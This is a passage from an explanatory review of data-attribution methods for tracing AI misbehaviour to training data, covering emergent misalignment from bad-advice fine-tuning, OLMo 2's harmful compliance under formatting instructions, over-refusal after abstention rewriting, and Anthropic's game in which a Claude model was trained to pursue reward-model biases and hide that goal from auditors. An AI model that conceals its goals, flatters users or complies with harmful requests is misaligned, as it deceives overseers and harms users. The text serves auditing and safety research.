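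Computing an influence function requires a gradient for the behaviour, which a judge's rating doesn't directly provide. Paulo and colleagues therefore used the ratings to weight the answers' gradients. For each question, they subtracted the average rating from each answer's rating and multiplied the result by that answer's gradient, then added up the products. This is a standard reinforcement learning method for estimating how a small change in the parameters would affect the average rating.

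For example, suppose three answers to one question get ratings of 1, 1 and 7. The average is 3, so the weights are −2, −2 and +4. The weights add up to zero, so anything that contributes equally to all three gradients, such as writing in English or giving advice at all, cancels out. This leaves the difference between the good answer and the bad ones. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar contrast in their grammar tests.

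The researchers ranked the training examples in two ways, with EK-FAC influence functions and with plain gradient similarity. They then deleted a fifth of the data and retrained the model 12 times, using four random starting points and three data orders. These are the results for career advice:

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
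| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a language model that classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe. The gap was also larger for influence scores than for WildGuard on the other two datasets, and EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity.

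Surprisingly, deleting the least influential examples of bad advice can make a model more misaligned. These examples seem to dilute the more influential ones. The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant, so the shorter training run doesn't explain the effect.

### How few examples are enough

Paulo and colleagues also trained models on only part of the data. A random 5%, or 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than the full set. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% they chose. In other runs, they trained on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, repeated to match the length of a full run. The most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment caused by the full set, while the least influential 1% produced almost none.

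The influence scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. The researchers divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment fell with each step down the ranking, with a few exceptions. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the top group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the bottom group lowered it by about the same amount. This is better evidence that the scores are accurate than a single deletion, which tests only one end of the ranking.

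However, some of the difference may have little to do with character and arise because the influential examples are better at teaching the model to give bad advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad advice less often within the training subject, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

### Why the better classifier doesn't filter better

In another test, half the training data was bad advice and half was good. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random bad example above a random good one. Yet deleting the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than deleting the fifth that WildGuard ranked highest.

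Deleting a fifth of the data cannot remove all the bad advice, so perfect labelling gives only a small advantage. All the examples WildGuard deleted were bad advice, compared with about 96% of those EK-FAC deleted. The remaining datasets were 37.5% and 38.5% bad advice, respectively. Because these proportions are so close, the outcome depends mostly on which bad examples remain, and EK-FAC had removed more of the potent ones.

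If a developer can delete as much data as it likes, the WildGuard classifier is the better tool here. It could remove nearly all the bad half and keep nearly all the good half, while EK-FAC would make many more mistakes. Attribution is more useful when the data has no clear boundary between good and bad, or when the developer can remove only a little of it.

WildGuard may also be a weak baseline for grading bad advice, since its developers built it to recognise unsafe text, and Paulo and colleagues think better measures of harmfulness could exist. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate method, in which an AI agent inspects a dataset before training and rates how strongly and how broadly it pushes a model towards misbehaviour. Adding these ratings to a classifier helped it find bad examples that the classifier alone and OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had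 missed. When the researchers removed the flagged examples from UltraChat, a real training set, models trained on the rest usually did better on multiple-choice tests of alignment, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### The most influential examples differ between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiment on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned, and in each one, deleting the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than deleting the least influential fifth.

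But those examples differed from model to model. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Chance alone can't account for this, because scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

Retraining confirmed the disagreement. When the researchers filtered the training data for OLMo, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, using another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than using the model's own. Scores from models in the same family didn't clearly agree more, and scores could transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction. An auditor therefore can't count on a small model to find the worst examples for a larger one, though its scores would usually be better than nothing.

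Results are more consistent across models for whole datasets than for individual examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in misalignment than the choice of model. A developer could perhaps use a smaller model to decide whether a dataset is dangerous, then compute influence scores on the full-size model to decide which examples to remove.

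The starting model also seems to affect the finer details of the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that how much harm spread from training to testing depended partly on how difficult the task was for the model.

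### What influential examples have in common

Nobody knows what makes one piece of bad advice more influential than another. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The length of an example and the model's loss on it were also poor predictors of influence.

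The most and least influential career examples look different. One of the ten most influential answers tells a mobile developer to wait for NASA to invite them to be a lead scientist. Another recommends learning COBOL or getting a certificate in typewriting to succeed in technology. Among the ten least influential, one suggests a beginners' Scrum course to an engineer with 14 years' experience, and another gives fairly sensible tips for moving into sales. A reader might conclude that blatant errors do the most damage.

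That conclusion doesn't fit well with the OpenAI experiments, in which subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of the conflict, because Wang and colleagues counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them. Ten examples from each end of one dataset are also too few to support a general rule.

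### Concept Influence: asking about a trait instead of an answer

An ordinary influence function starts from particular answers, so the training examples it ranks highest may share those answers' subject or wording rather than the behaviour the auditor cares about. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a different query. The researchers came mostly from FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, and EleutherAI, and two of them also worked on the bad-advice study.

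Their method uses a probe, a direction in the model's activations that stands for a trait such as "evil". If a is the list of activations at one layer and v is the probe, then v·a measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence replaces the loss on the query q with this quantity:

score(z) = ∇(v·a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The rest of the formula is unchanged, with H as the Hessian and L(z) as the loss on training example z. The formula now estimates how z affects the strength of the trait while the model processes certain words, rather than how z affects the probability of those words. The auditor still has to supply answers that show the trait, but their exact wording should matter less.

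The researchers illustrate the difference with a violent answer about revenge that also mentions identity checks and privacy laws. They used a sparse autoencoder to group the training data by theme. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave the most weight to slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

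### Cheaper scores from persona vectors

Kowal and colleagues derived two much faster scores from this formula. Let J be the matrix that describes how the activations change with each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇(v·a(q)) = J(q)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

score(z) ≈ vᵀ J(q) J(z)ᵀ g.

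The product J(q)J(z)ᵀ describes how an update on the training example would carry over to the query. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so the researchers replace it with the identity matrix too, which leaves vᵀg.

Finally, they approximate g. Training pushes the activations away from those for the model's own answer y′ and towards those for the training answer y. Apart from sign and scale, this gives the projection difference:

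v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where x is the user's request. Leaving out the model's own answer gives an even simpler score, the vector filter: v·a(x, y).

Suppose one training answer scores 5.0 on the "evil" probe and the model's own answer to the same request scores 4.8. Another training answer scores 3.0, and the model's own scores 0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, by 2.5 to 0.2, because the model already answers the first request in much the same way and has little to learn from that example.

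Kowal and colleagues credit the projection difference to a 2025 paper on persona vectors by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is a probe for a character trait, typically the difference between a model's average activations on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form mostly early in pretraining and still work after later training. An auditor can therefore score a dataset before anyone trains on it. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction for certain traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked instead.

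The derivation relates the fast scores to influence functions, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Replacing J(q)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix removes the term that links training on one text to behaviour on another. The remaining vector filter measures how closely a text resembles a trait, so it is a form of retrieval.

### Results on four datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed examples from parts of the ranking and retrained the models. A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users.

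When the trait tested was evil and the model was Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The fast scores beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. They did much worse on mathematics, where wrong answers don't look evil even if training on many of them makes a model worse. The vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful mathematics examples at all.

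No method performed best in every case. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice, perhaps because the model was already somewhat sycophantic and the comparison with its own answers mattered more. For Llama, the vector-based methods generally outperformed influence functions, though insecure code didn't make that model misaligned.

Training on only the top 10–20% of examples sometimes made a model far worse than training on all of them. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full code dataset and roughly ten times that after training on a selected subset.

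The comparison may put influence functions at a slight disadvantage because Kowal and colleagues computed them from the most evil answers alone, without subtracting what those answers share with good ones. Neither study compares Concept Influence with the later EleutherAI experiment's judge-weighted query, which removes much of the same irrelevant material in another way.

The methods also differ greatly in speed. These are the times for scoring 1,000 training examples:

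| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to Concept Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |
| Influence function | 1,161 | about 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.5 |

At these rates, a million examples would take about two weeks with Concept Influence and 16 hours with the vector filter. The actual gap is wider, because the times for the two slow methods don't include approximating the inverse Hessian.

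### Results on real conversations

The researchers also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote to train AI assistants. About 2–3% of it is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3.

The researchers then trained models on only the examples that each method ranked as safest. The vector filter gave the best result. A model trained on 5% of the data still scored 67 for following instructions and 0.8 for evil. Concept Influence did about as well as ordinary influence functions on very small subsets and better on larger ones.

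The method that needed the least compute kept the benefit of the training and avoided most of the harm, which makes it attractive to developers. But the harm was small to begin with, less than two points on a 100-point scale. A model trained on a twentieth of the data also has less opportunity to change, so the lower evil score may be partly due to the smaller dataset rather than the filter's choice of examples.

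### What a modest change proves

Deleting a fifth of the career advice lowered misalignment from 45% to 40%, a small improvement for a method meant to find the worst examples. This is probably because the data was redundant. The deletion left 4,720 examples, 16 times the 295 that were enough to misalign the model, and those remaining examples could still cause most of the misalignment even if every deleted example was potent. The removal test therefore underestimates what the deleted examples could do by themselves, and training on them alone is a better test.

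The result is good evidence that the ranking reflects a real effect of training. Random deletions of the same size changed almost nothing, the researchers averaged over 12 runs, and the same pattern appeared in three datasets and 11 models. But the deletions did not repair the model, because two answers in five were still misaligned. Wang and colleagues came much closer to a repair by adding data instead of deleting it. About 120 examples of secure code brought a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code almost back to normal.

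The exact percentages deserve little weight. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of model answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5–5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. The length of the test questions matters as well, according to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*

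These problems affect comparisons between studies more than comparisons within one. Paulo and colleagues used the same questions, judge and cut-off for every deletion, and a slightly different cut-off gave the same pattern. When they removed a leading phrase that Gupta and colleagues had criticised from the judge's instructions, the scores barely changed. The difference between 40% and 55% is therefore more trustworthy than either number.

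### Whether the query builds in the answer

Paulo and colleagues computed their influence scores from the same 44 questions they later used to test the retrained models, so the scores might identify examples that affect answers to those questions and little else.

They checked this in two ways. Computing the scores from only 22 questions worked about as well, although the final test still included those 22. The better check divided the questions into three types: everyday advice, safety emergencies, and opinions about the world. Scores computed from one type predicted how training would affect answers to the other two types almost as well as they did for the same type. The method therefore seems to find examples that cause harm beyond the questions in the query.

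The judge is harder to rule out as a source of bias. The same language model supplied the query weights and rated the retrained models, so the scores could partly identify examples that teach whatever this judge rates as bad. Its ratings correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, which makes a bias unique to this judge unlikely, but both models could share a bias.

The meaning of "broad" misalignment also depends on the questions. The models failed most often on questions about safety emergencies, which, like the training data, involve requests for advice. A model trained to give bad career advice that then gives bad advice about burning oil has generalised, but not very far. The models less often expressed malicious opinions about humanity, which are much further from the training data.

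Concept Influence depends even more on the auditor's assumptions, because the auditor chooses the trait. A probe for evil can find data that makes a model evil, but it may miss data that causes a problem nobody thought to look for. Retraining protects against some mistakes because the judge rates the model's answers without using the probe, so a high score without retraining is much weaker evidence.

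Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show how poorly a document's resemblance to misalignment can predict its effect in fine-tuning. They took directions that made models misaligned when strengthened, and searched a million web documents for the ones that activated each direction most. The documents they found featured villains, domination and mockery. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a direction strengthened it in 21 of 23 cases.

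But the models didn't become coherently misaligned, even after the researchers turned selected documents into answers to suitable questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with far less incoherence. The same model's rate was 4.0% when the new questions and answers were inspired by random documents.

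Both the content and its form therefore mattered. Web pages don't look much like an assistant's answers, and text written by a language model may have other properties that help it change a model's behaviour. Vetter and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. The models' pretraining data is undisclosed, so they searched a public substitute and can't say whether the models were trained on the documents they found.

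## Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2 to its preference data

Ai2's OLMo 2 7B started complying with some harmful requests after a stage of training that normally makes models better behaved. Nobody caused this fault on purpose, so it is a more realistic test of whether attribution can find a cause than the bad-advice datasets, which researchers wrote to misalign a model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how two researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, traced the fault to the model's training data and then changed the data to see whether the fault went away.

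### The fault

This stage used preference data, in which each item is a prompt with one accepted answer and one rejected answer. Ai2 trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes accepted answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Ai2 also released the model from just before this stage, so the researchers could compare the two versions.

Both versions refused to "write a message spreading false information about a competitor". When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused every time, but the DPO version complied in 95% of attempts. Other instructions about length, tone or format had a similar effect, and the effect was stronger in the larger OLMo 2 32B.

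To measure the fault, the researchers took 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They generated 100 answers to each prompt and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score each answer for harm.

The preference data contains about 378,000 pairs. Ai2 had several models from a pool of 20 answer each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The best answer became the accepted one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions might well score a smear of exactly the requested length above a polite refusal. This is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the fault.

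### Matching training pairs to the behaviour

The method compares two differences in the model's activations. The first, the behaviour vector, describes how the model's answers changed during DPO. For a prompt x, the researchers ran both versions' answers through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted:

b = a(x, DPO answer) − a(x, earlier answer).

The second, the datapoint vector, describes what a training pair teaches:

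d = a(x, accepted answer) − a(x, rejected answer).

The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, b·d / (|b| |d|).

For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, one that rises when an answer complies and one that rises with its length. Let the behaviour vector be (4, 1), so the model mainly became more compliant and also slightly more long-winded. These are the scores of three training pairs:

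| Training pair | Datapoint vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer complies, rejected answer refuses | (3, 0) | 0.97 |
| Accepted answer refuses, rejected answer complies | (−3, 0) | −0.97 |
| Both comply, accepted answer is longer | (0, 2) | 0.24 |

The subtraction removes what the two answers share, such as their subject. The method extends persona vectors from character traits to any behaviour that differs between two versions of a model. Like persona vectors, it measures only resemblance, so evidence about the cause has to come from retraining.

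The researchers averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts into a single probe. To find these prompts, they had xAI's Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept a request only if the DPO model sometimes complied when the instructions were present but never when they were absent, and the earlier model refused in both cases. Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present. The probe therefore seems to represent this particular fault rather than harmfulness in general.

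In the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Most of the requests were for crude or sexual comedy, and one was for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. The five lowest-scoring pairs were the reverse, so the data was training the model both to comply and to refuse. In one of these pairs, the accepted answer refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

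### What happened when the researchers changed the data

The researchers ranked all the pairs, changed the data, and repeated the DPO stage from the same starting point. These are the largest reductions in harmful answers, compared with retraining on the original data:

| Change to the data | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
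| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

The first result is the best evidence that the ranking found real causes. Removing 8% of the data eliminated well over half of the harmful compliance, and the 120 test prompts were not among the 150 used to build the probe. The reduction also persisted when the researchers added two instructions of different types to each request, though they tested this on only ten prompts.

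The 84% figure needs more caution. To choose the four models, the researchers calculated what share of each model's accepted answers fell among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They did this with four rankings, and each produced a different set of four models. The best set came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors and keeps the highest score. Picking the best of four attempts makes the result look somewhat better than an auditor should expect from one. Dropping whole models also removes far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000, would include an answer from at least one of the four.

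Removing the 30,000 pairs did not noticeably affect the model's ability to do mathematics or follow instructions. Swapping the labels slightly lowered its score on school mathematics problems. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Goodfire suggests that the preference data contains systematically mislabelled pairs, which is hard to dispute for clearly dangerous requests. But a developer could reasonably want its model to write a rude poem about a politician, and swapping which response is marked as preferred would teach the model to refuse. Attribution can find the pairs that made the model more compliant, but someone has to decide which of them are errors.

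### Two other ways to rank the pairs

The researchers compared the probe with two alternatives. In one, a GPT-5-mini judge rated the toxicity of both answers in every pair, and the researchers ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. Asking the judge to consider formatting instructions as well made no significant difference.

The other was LESS, a gradient method that they adapted to preference data. They trained a small set of added parameters on 5% of the pairs, computed a gradient for every pair at several points during training, and compressed the gradients by random projection. They compared these gradients with those of the 150 prompts, treating the harmful answer as accepted and the harmless one as rejected.

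With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe reduced harmful answers most, but the judge and LESS both did better at the smallest removal. An auditor who can remove only a little data might therefore prefer the judge or LESS, while the probe seems better at finding the many pairs that each contributed to harmful compliance. LESS doesn't use the Hessian, so the comparison doesn't show how well EK-FAC influence functions would have done.

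Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe (12 hours on an H100), $320 with LESS (128 hours) and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't cover building the probe, and neither the $30 nor the $320 covers finding the 150 prompts that both methods used. To find them, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests from both versions of the model, with and without the formatting instructions, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. At the judge's price of $500 for about 756,000 answers, that scoring would have cost about $2,100. An auditor who already has good examples of the fault can skip most of this work.

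An activation-based method that needs little compute did best on data that visibly resembled the behaviour, as in Kowal and colleagues' test on real conversations. Goodfire's probe might do much worse on data that causes harm without looking harmful, as Kowal and colleagues' vector filter did.

All three rankings require the auditor to know the fault already. The researchers also tried to find faults without that knowledge. They calculated behaviour vectors for random LMSYS prompts, compared them with random training pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. Some groups reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. The training pairs in one of these rewarded compliance, but those in the other rewarded refusal, and the model had learned to comply from them anyway. Goodfire does not claim that this technique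 alone would have rediscovered the original fault.

### Why changing an example can do more than deleting it

The formula for DPO suggests why swapping labels worked better than removing pairs. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(βm),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), β is a constant, and m measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. The gradient is −βσ(−βm)∇m. At the start of training m is zero, so the gradient is −(β/2)∇m. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of m and turns the gradient into +(β/2)∇m.

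Removing a pair therefore takes away a push towards compliance, while swapping its labels replaces that push with an equal one towards refusal. At the start of training, swapping changes the total push by twice as much as removal does. It couldn't have reduced the fault by twice as much, because removal had already eliminated 63% of it.

Ordinary fine-tuning data has no rejected answer to swap, but a developer can write a new answer. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues compared this with deletion. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from the data that Ai2 used for OLMo 2. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

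Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC influence functions to find the 1,600 examples (2.5%) that should most encourage abstention and the 1,600 that should most discourage it. In one example from the second group, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer compared them confidently. They then deleted the chosen examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers with one of 80 stock refusals such as "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question". They retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

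Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects that often went in the wrong direction, and changing the weights or the number of examples didn't help. Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
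| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Adding 1,600 refusals to the data could make any model more cautious, so the comparison with random examples is important. Rewriting the influential examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in every case, though the difference was small for Gemma's discouraging examples. The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the discouraging examples, the share of OLMo 2 7B's abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%.

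Suppose an example's original answer pushes the model away from abstaining with a strength of 1, and a stock refusal to the same question would push it towards abstaining with a strength of 5. Deleting the example would shift the model towards abstaining by 1, while replacing the answer with the refusal would shift it by 6. The original answer's effect may therefore be too small to notice after retraining, even when the question is very useful for teaching the model to abstain.

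This also limits what a successful rewrite proves. The influence scores predicted the effects of the original answers, and the deletion test gave those predictions little support. Rewriting shows that the chosen questions are useful places to intervene, but not that their original answers caused the behaviour. Similarly, for the OLMo 2 fault, the 63% reduction from removal is evidence about the cause, while the 78% reduction from swapping also includes the effect of teaching the model to refuse.

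Deletion failed here, but this doesn't contradict the OLMo 2 result. The Goodfire researchers removed a larger share of the data (8% instead of 2.5%), and the pairs they removed taught the fault quite directly.

Luo and colleagues also tried choosing examples with a probe for unanswerable questions. Rewriting those examples to encourage abstention had a much smaller effect than rewriting examples chosen with influence functions, probably because many of the original answers already abstained. The probe selected examples by question type, regardless of what a model would learn from the answers. Goodfire's datapoint vector avoids this problem by subtracting one answer from the other. In a wider comparison on OLMo 2 1B, influence functions also outperformed TRAK and plain gradient similarity.

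The safety results were more mixed. On OLMo 2 7B, Luo and colleagues rewrote the examples that should most encourage refusal, using stock refusals that mention safety rules. The model's score for resisting one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training, rose from 0.79 to 0.88. Rewriting random examples left it at 0.80, and deleting the examples that should most discourage refusal left it at 0.78. But the score on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues interpret this drop as a tendency to refuse harmless requests. That is plausible, but the score also fell to 0.25 when they rewrote the same examples to encourage compliance, so the drop probably reflects other errors as well.

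### IF-Guide: penalising toxic words instead of deleting documents

Deleting examples by influence score had also worked poorly in pretraining. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models produce less toxic text, such as insults and threats. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text. They then used EK-FAC, with a set of toxic passages as the query, to find the most influential examples, deleted them and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

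Coalson and colleagues found two reasons for this. High scores often came from common words and punctuation, which appear in toxic and harmless text alike. And a long document may contain only one toxic sentence, so a single score for the whole document can miss it or condemn everything around it. IF-Guide therefore scores each token separately and subtracts the influence on harmless passages:

score(token) = [∇L(toxic) − ∇L(safe)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token),

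where L(toxic) and L(safe) are the average losses on toxic and harmless passages. The method marks tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents that contain the most of them, and adds the tokens next to them. It stops when it has marked 2% of the training data.

The developer keeps these tokens in the data but reverses their effect. For ordinary tokens, training raises the probability that the model gives to the correct one. For marked tokens, it lowers that probability:

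loss = −(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over marked tokens).

The researchers set λ to 1. The model still reads the toxic words as context for what follows, but learns not to produce them.

They tested the models on up to 10,000 prompts, with 25 continuations each. The table shows results for Pythia-1B. The first column gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better, and the last column is accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage:

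| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Final-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Delete text with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Delete text a classifier finds toxic | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD (steers each word choice during generation) | 13.8% | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

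IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most but also harmed the model's general ability the most. The harm was much smaller when the researchers first trained a model normally and then continued training it with IF-Guide. In those experiments, which included a model with 12 billion parameters, perplexity rose by at most 6.5%, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation still fell by a factor of 4 to 11.

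The table probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the same classifier, Detoxify, chose the toxic passages for the query and judged the results. When Coalson and colleagues used a different classifier, designed to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotypes, the method reduced the share for Pythia-1B from 56.3% to 23.0%. That is a factor of 2.4 instead of 9, and only slightly better than RAD's 27.8%. The table also compares filters that delete text with a method that penalises it, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better attribution.

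For models with about a billion parameters, choosing the tokens with scores from Pythia-160M gave similar results to using scores from the larger models themselves. For bad advice, by contrast, the most influential examples varied a lot between models. Scores may simply be more consistent across models for toxic language.

### Filtering out the neutral words

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses the same problem of common words. Its method, denoised representation attribution (DRA), uses a few unsafe texts to search for training examples with similar activations or gradients. Unsafe texts also contain many neutral words that make them fluent, and these can dominate the comparison.

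For example, suppose 5% of the words in two texts express the same unsafe idea and the rest cover unrelated subjects. Suppose also that each unsafe word contributes the vector u, each neutral word contributes n₁ in the first text and n₂ in the second, and these three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The texts' averages are then 0.05u + 0.95n₁ and 0.05u + 0.95n₂, and their cosine similarity is 0.0025 / 0.905, or about 0.003. Without the neutral words, it would be 1.

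DRA reduces the contribution of neutral words in both the unsafe texts and the training data. It significantly improved existing attribution methods at filtering out jailbreak examples and detecting gender bias, and it outperformed leading filters on both tasks. Most of those filters rely on moderation classifiers, which take a lot of computation to train and recognise only a fixed list of categories. With DRA, an auditor who discovers a new kind of unsafe behaviour can search for its sources with a handful of examples, but will probably miss unsafe data that doesn't resemble them.

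## Hidden goals and hidden traits: when reading the data reveals the cause

An auditor can find the cause of a model's fault by searching for similar text only if the training data that caused the fault resembles it. Two experiments from 2025 show opposite extremes. In Anthropic's auditing game, a model learned about its hidden goal from readable text, and searching the training data helped auditors find the goal. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from lists of numbers that give a reader no hint of it.

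### How Anthropic planted a goal

Nobody can tell what an audit of an ordinary model has missed, so for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 biases for them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. For example, the fictional reward models preferred recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and Python variable names that broke the usual naming convention. The researchers taught a version of Claude about the biases and trained it to put high scores from reward models ahead of what people wanted. They then trained it to conceal this goal when asked about it.

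Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three had its parameters and a sample of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send prompts through an API and did not find it.

The successful teams had the model's parameters as well as its training data, so the game shows that access matters but not how much the data contributed. One technique didn't use the training data. Researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, and the text sometimes revealed the goal because they had trained the model to hide it only in the assistant's messages.

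### What searching the data contributed

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives better evidence about individual tools. AI agents played the same game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. An agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which matches texts by meaning, were crucial to finding the goal.

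Interpretability tools and training data searches complement each other. In one run, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. An auditor who finds such a habit can search the training data for it and may find a document that explains it.

The success rates could be too optimistic, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent. The search had an easy target too, and Anthropic already knew the cause of the behaviour. In a real audit, a harmless article about flawed reward models might match the query as well as the text that caused the behaviour, and the auditor would have to retrain the model to find out which one caused it.

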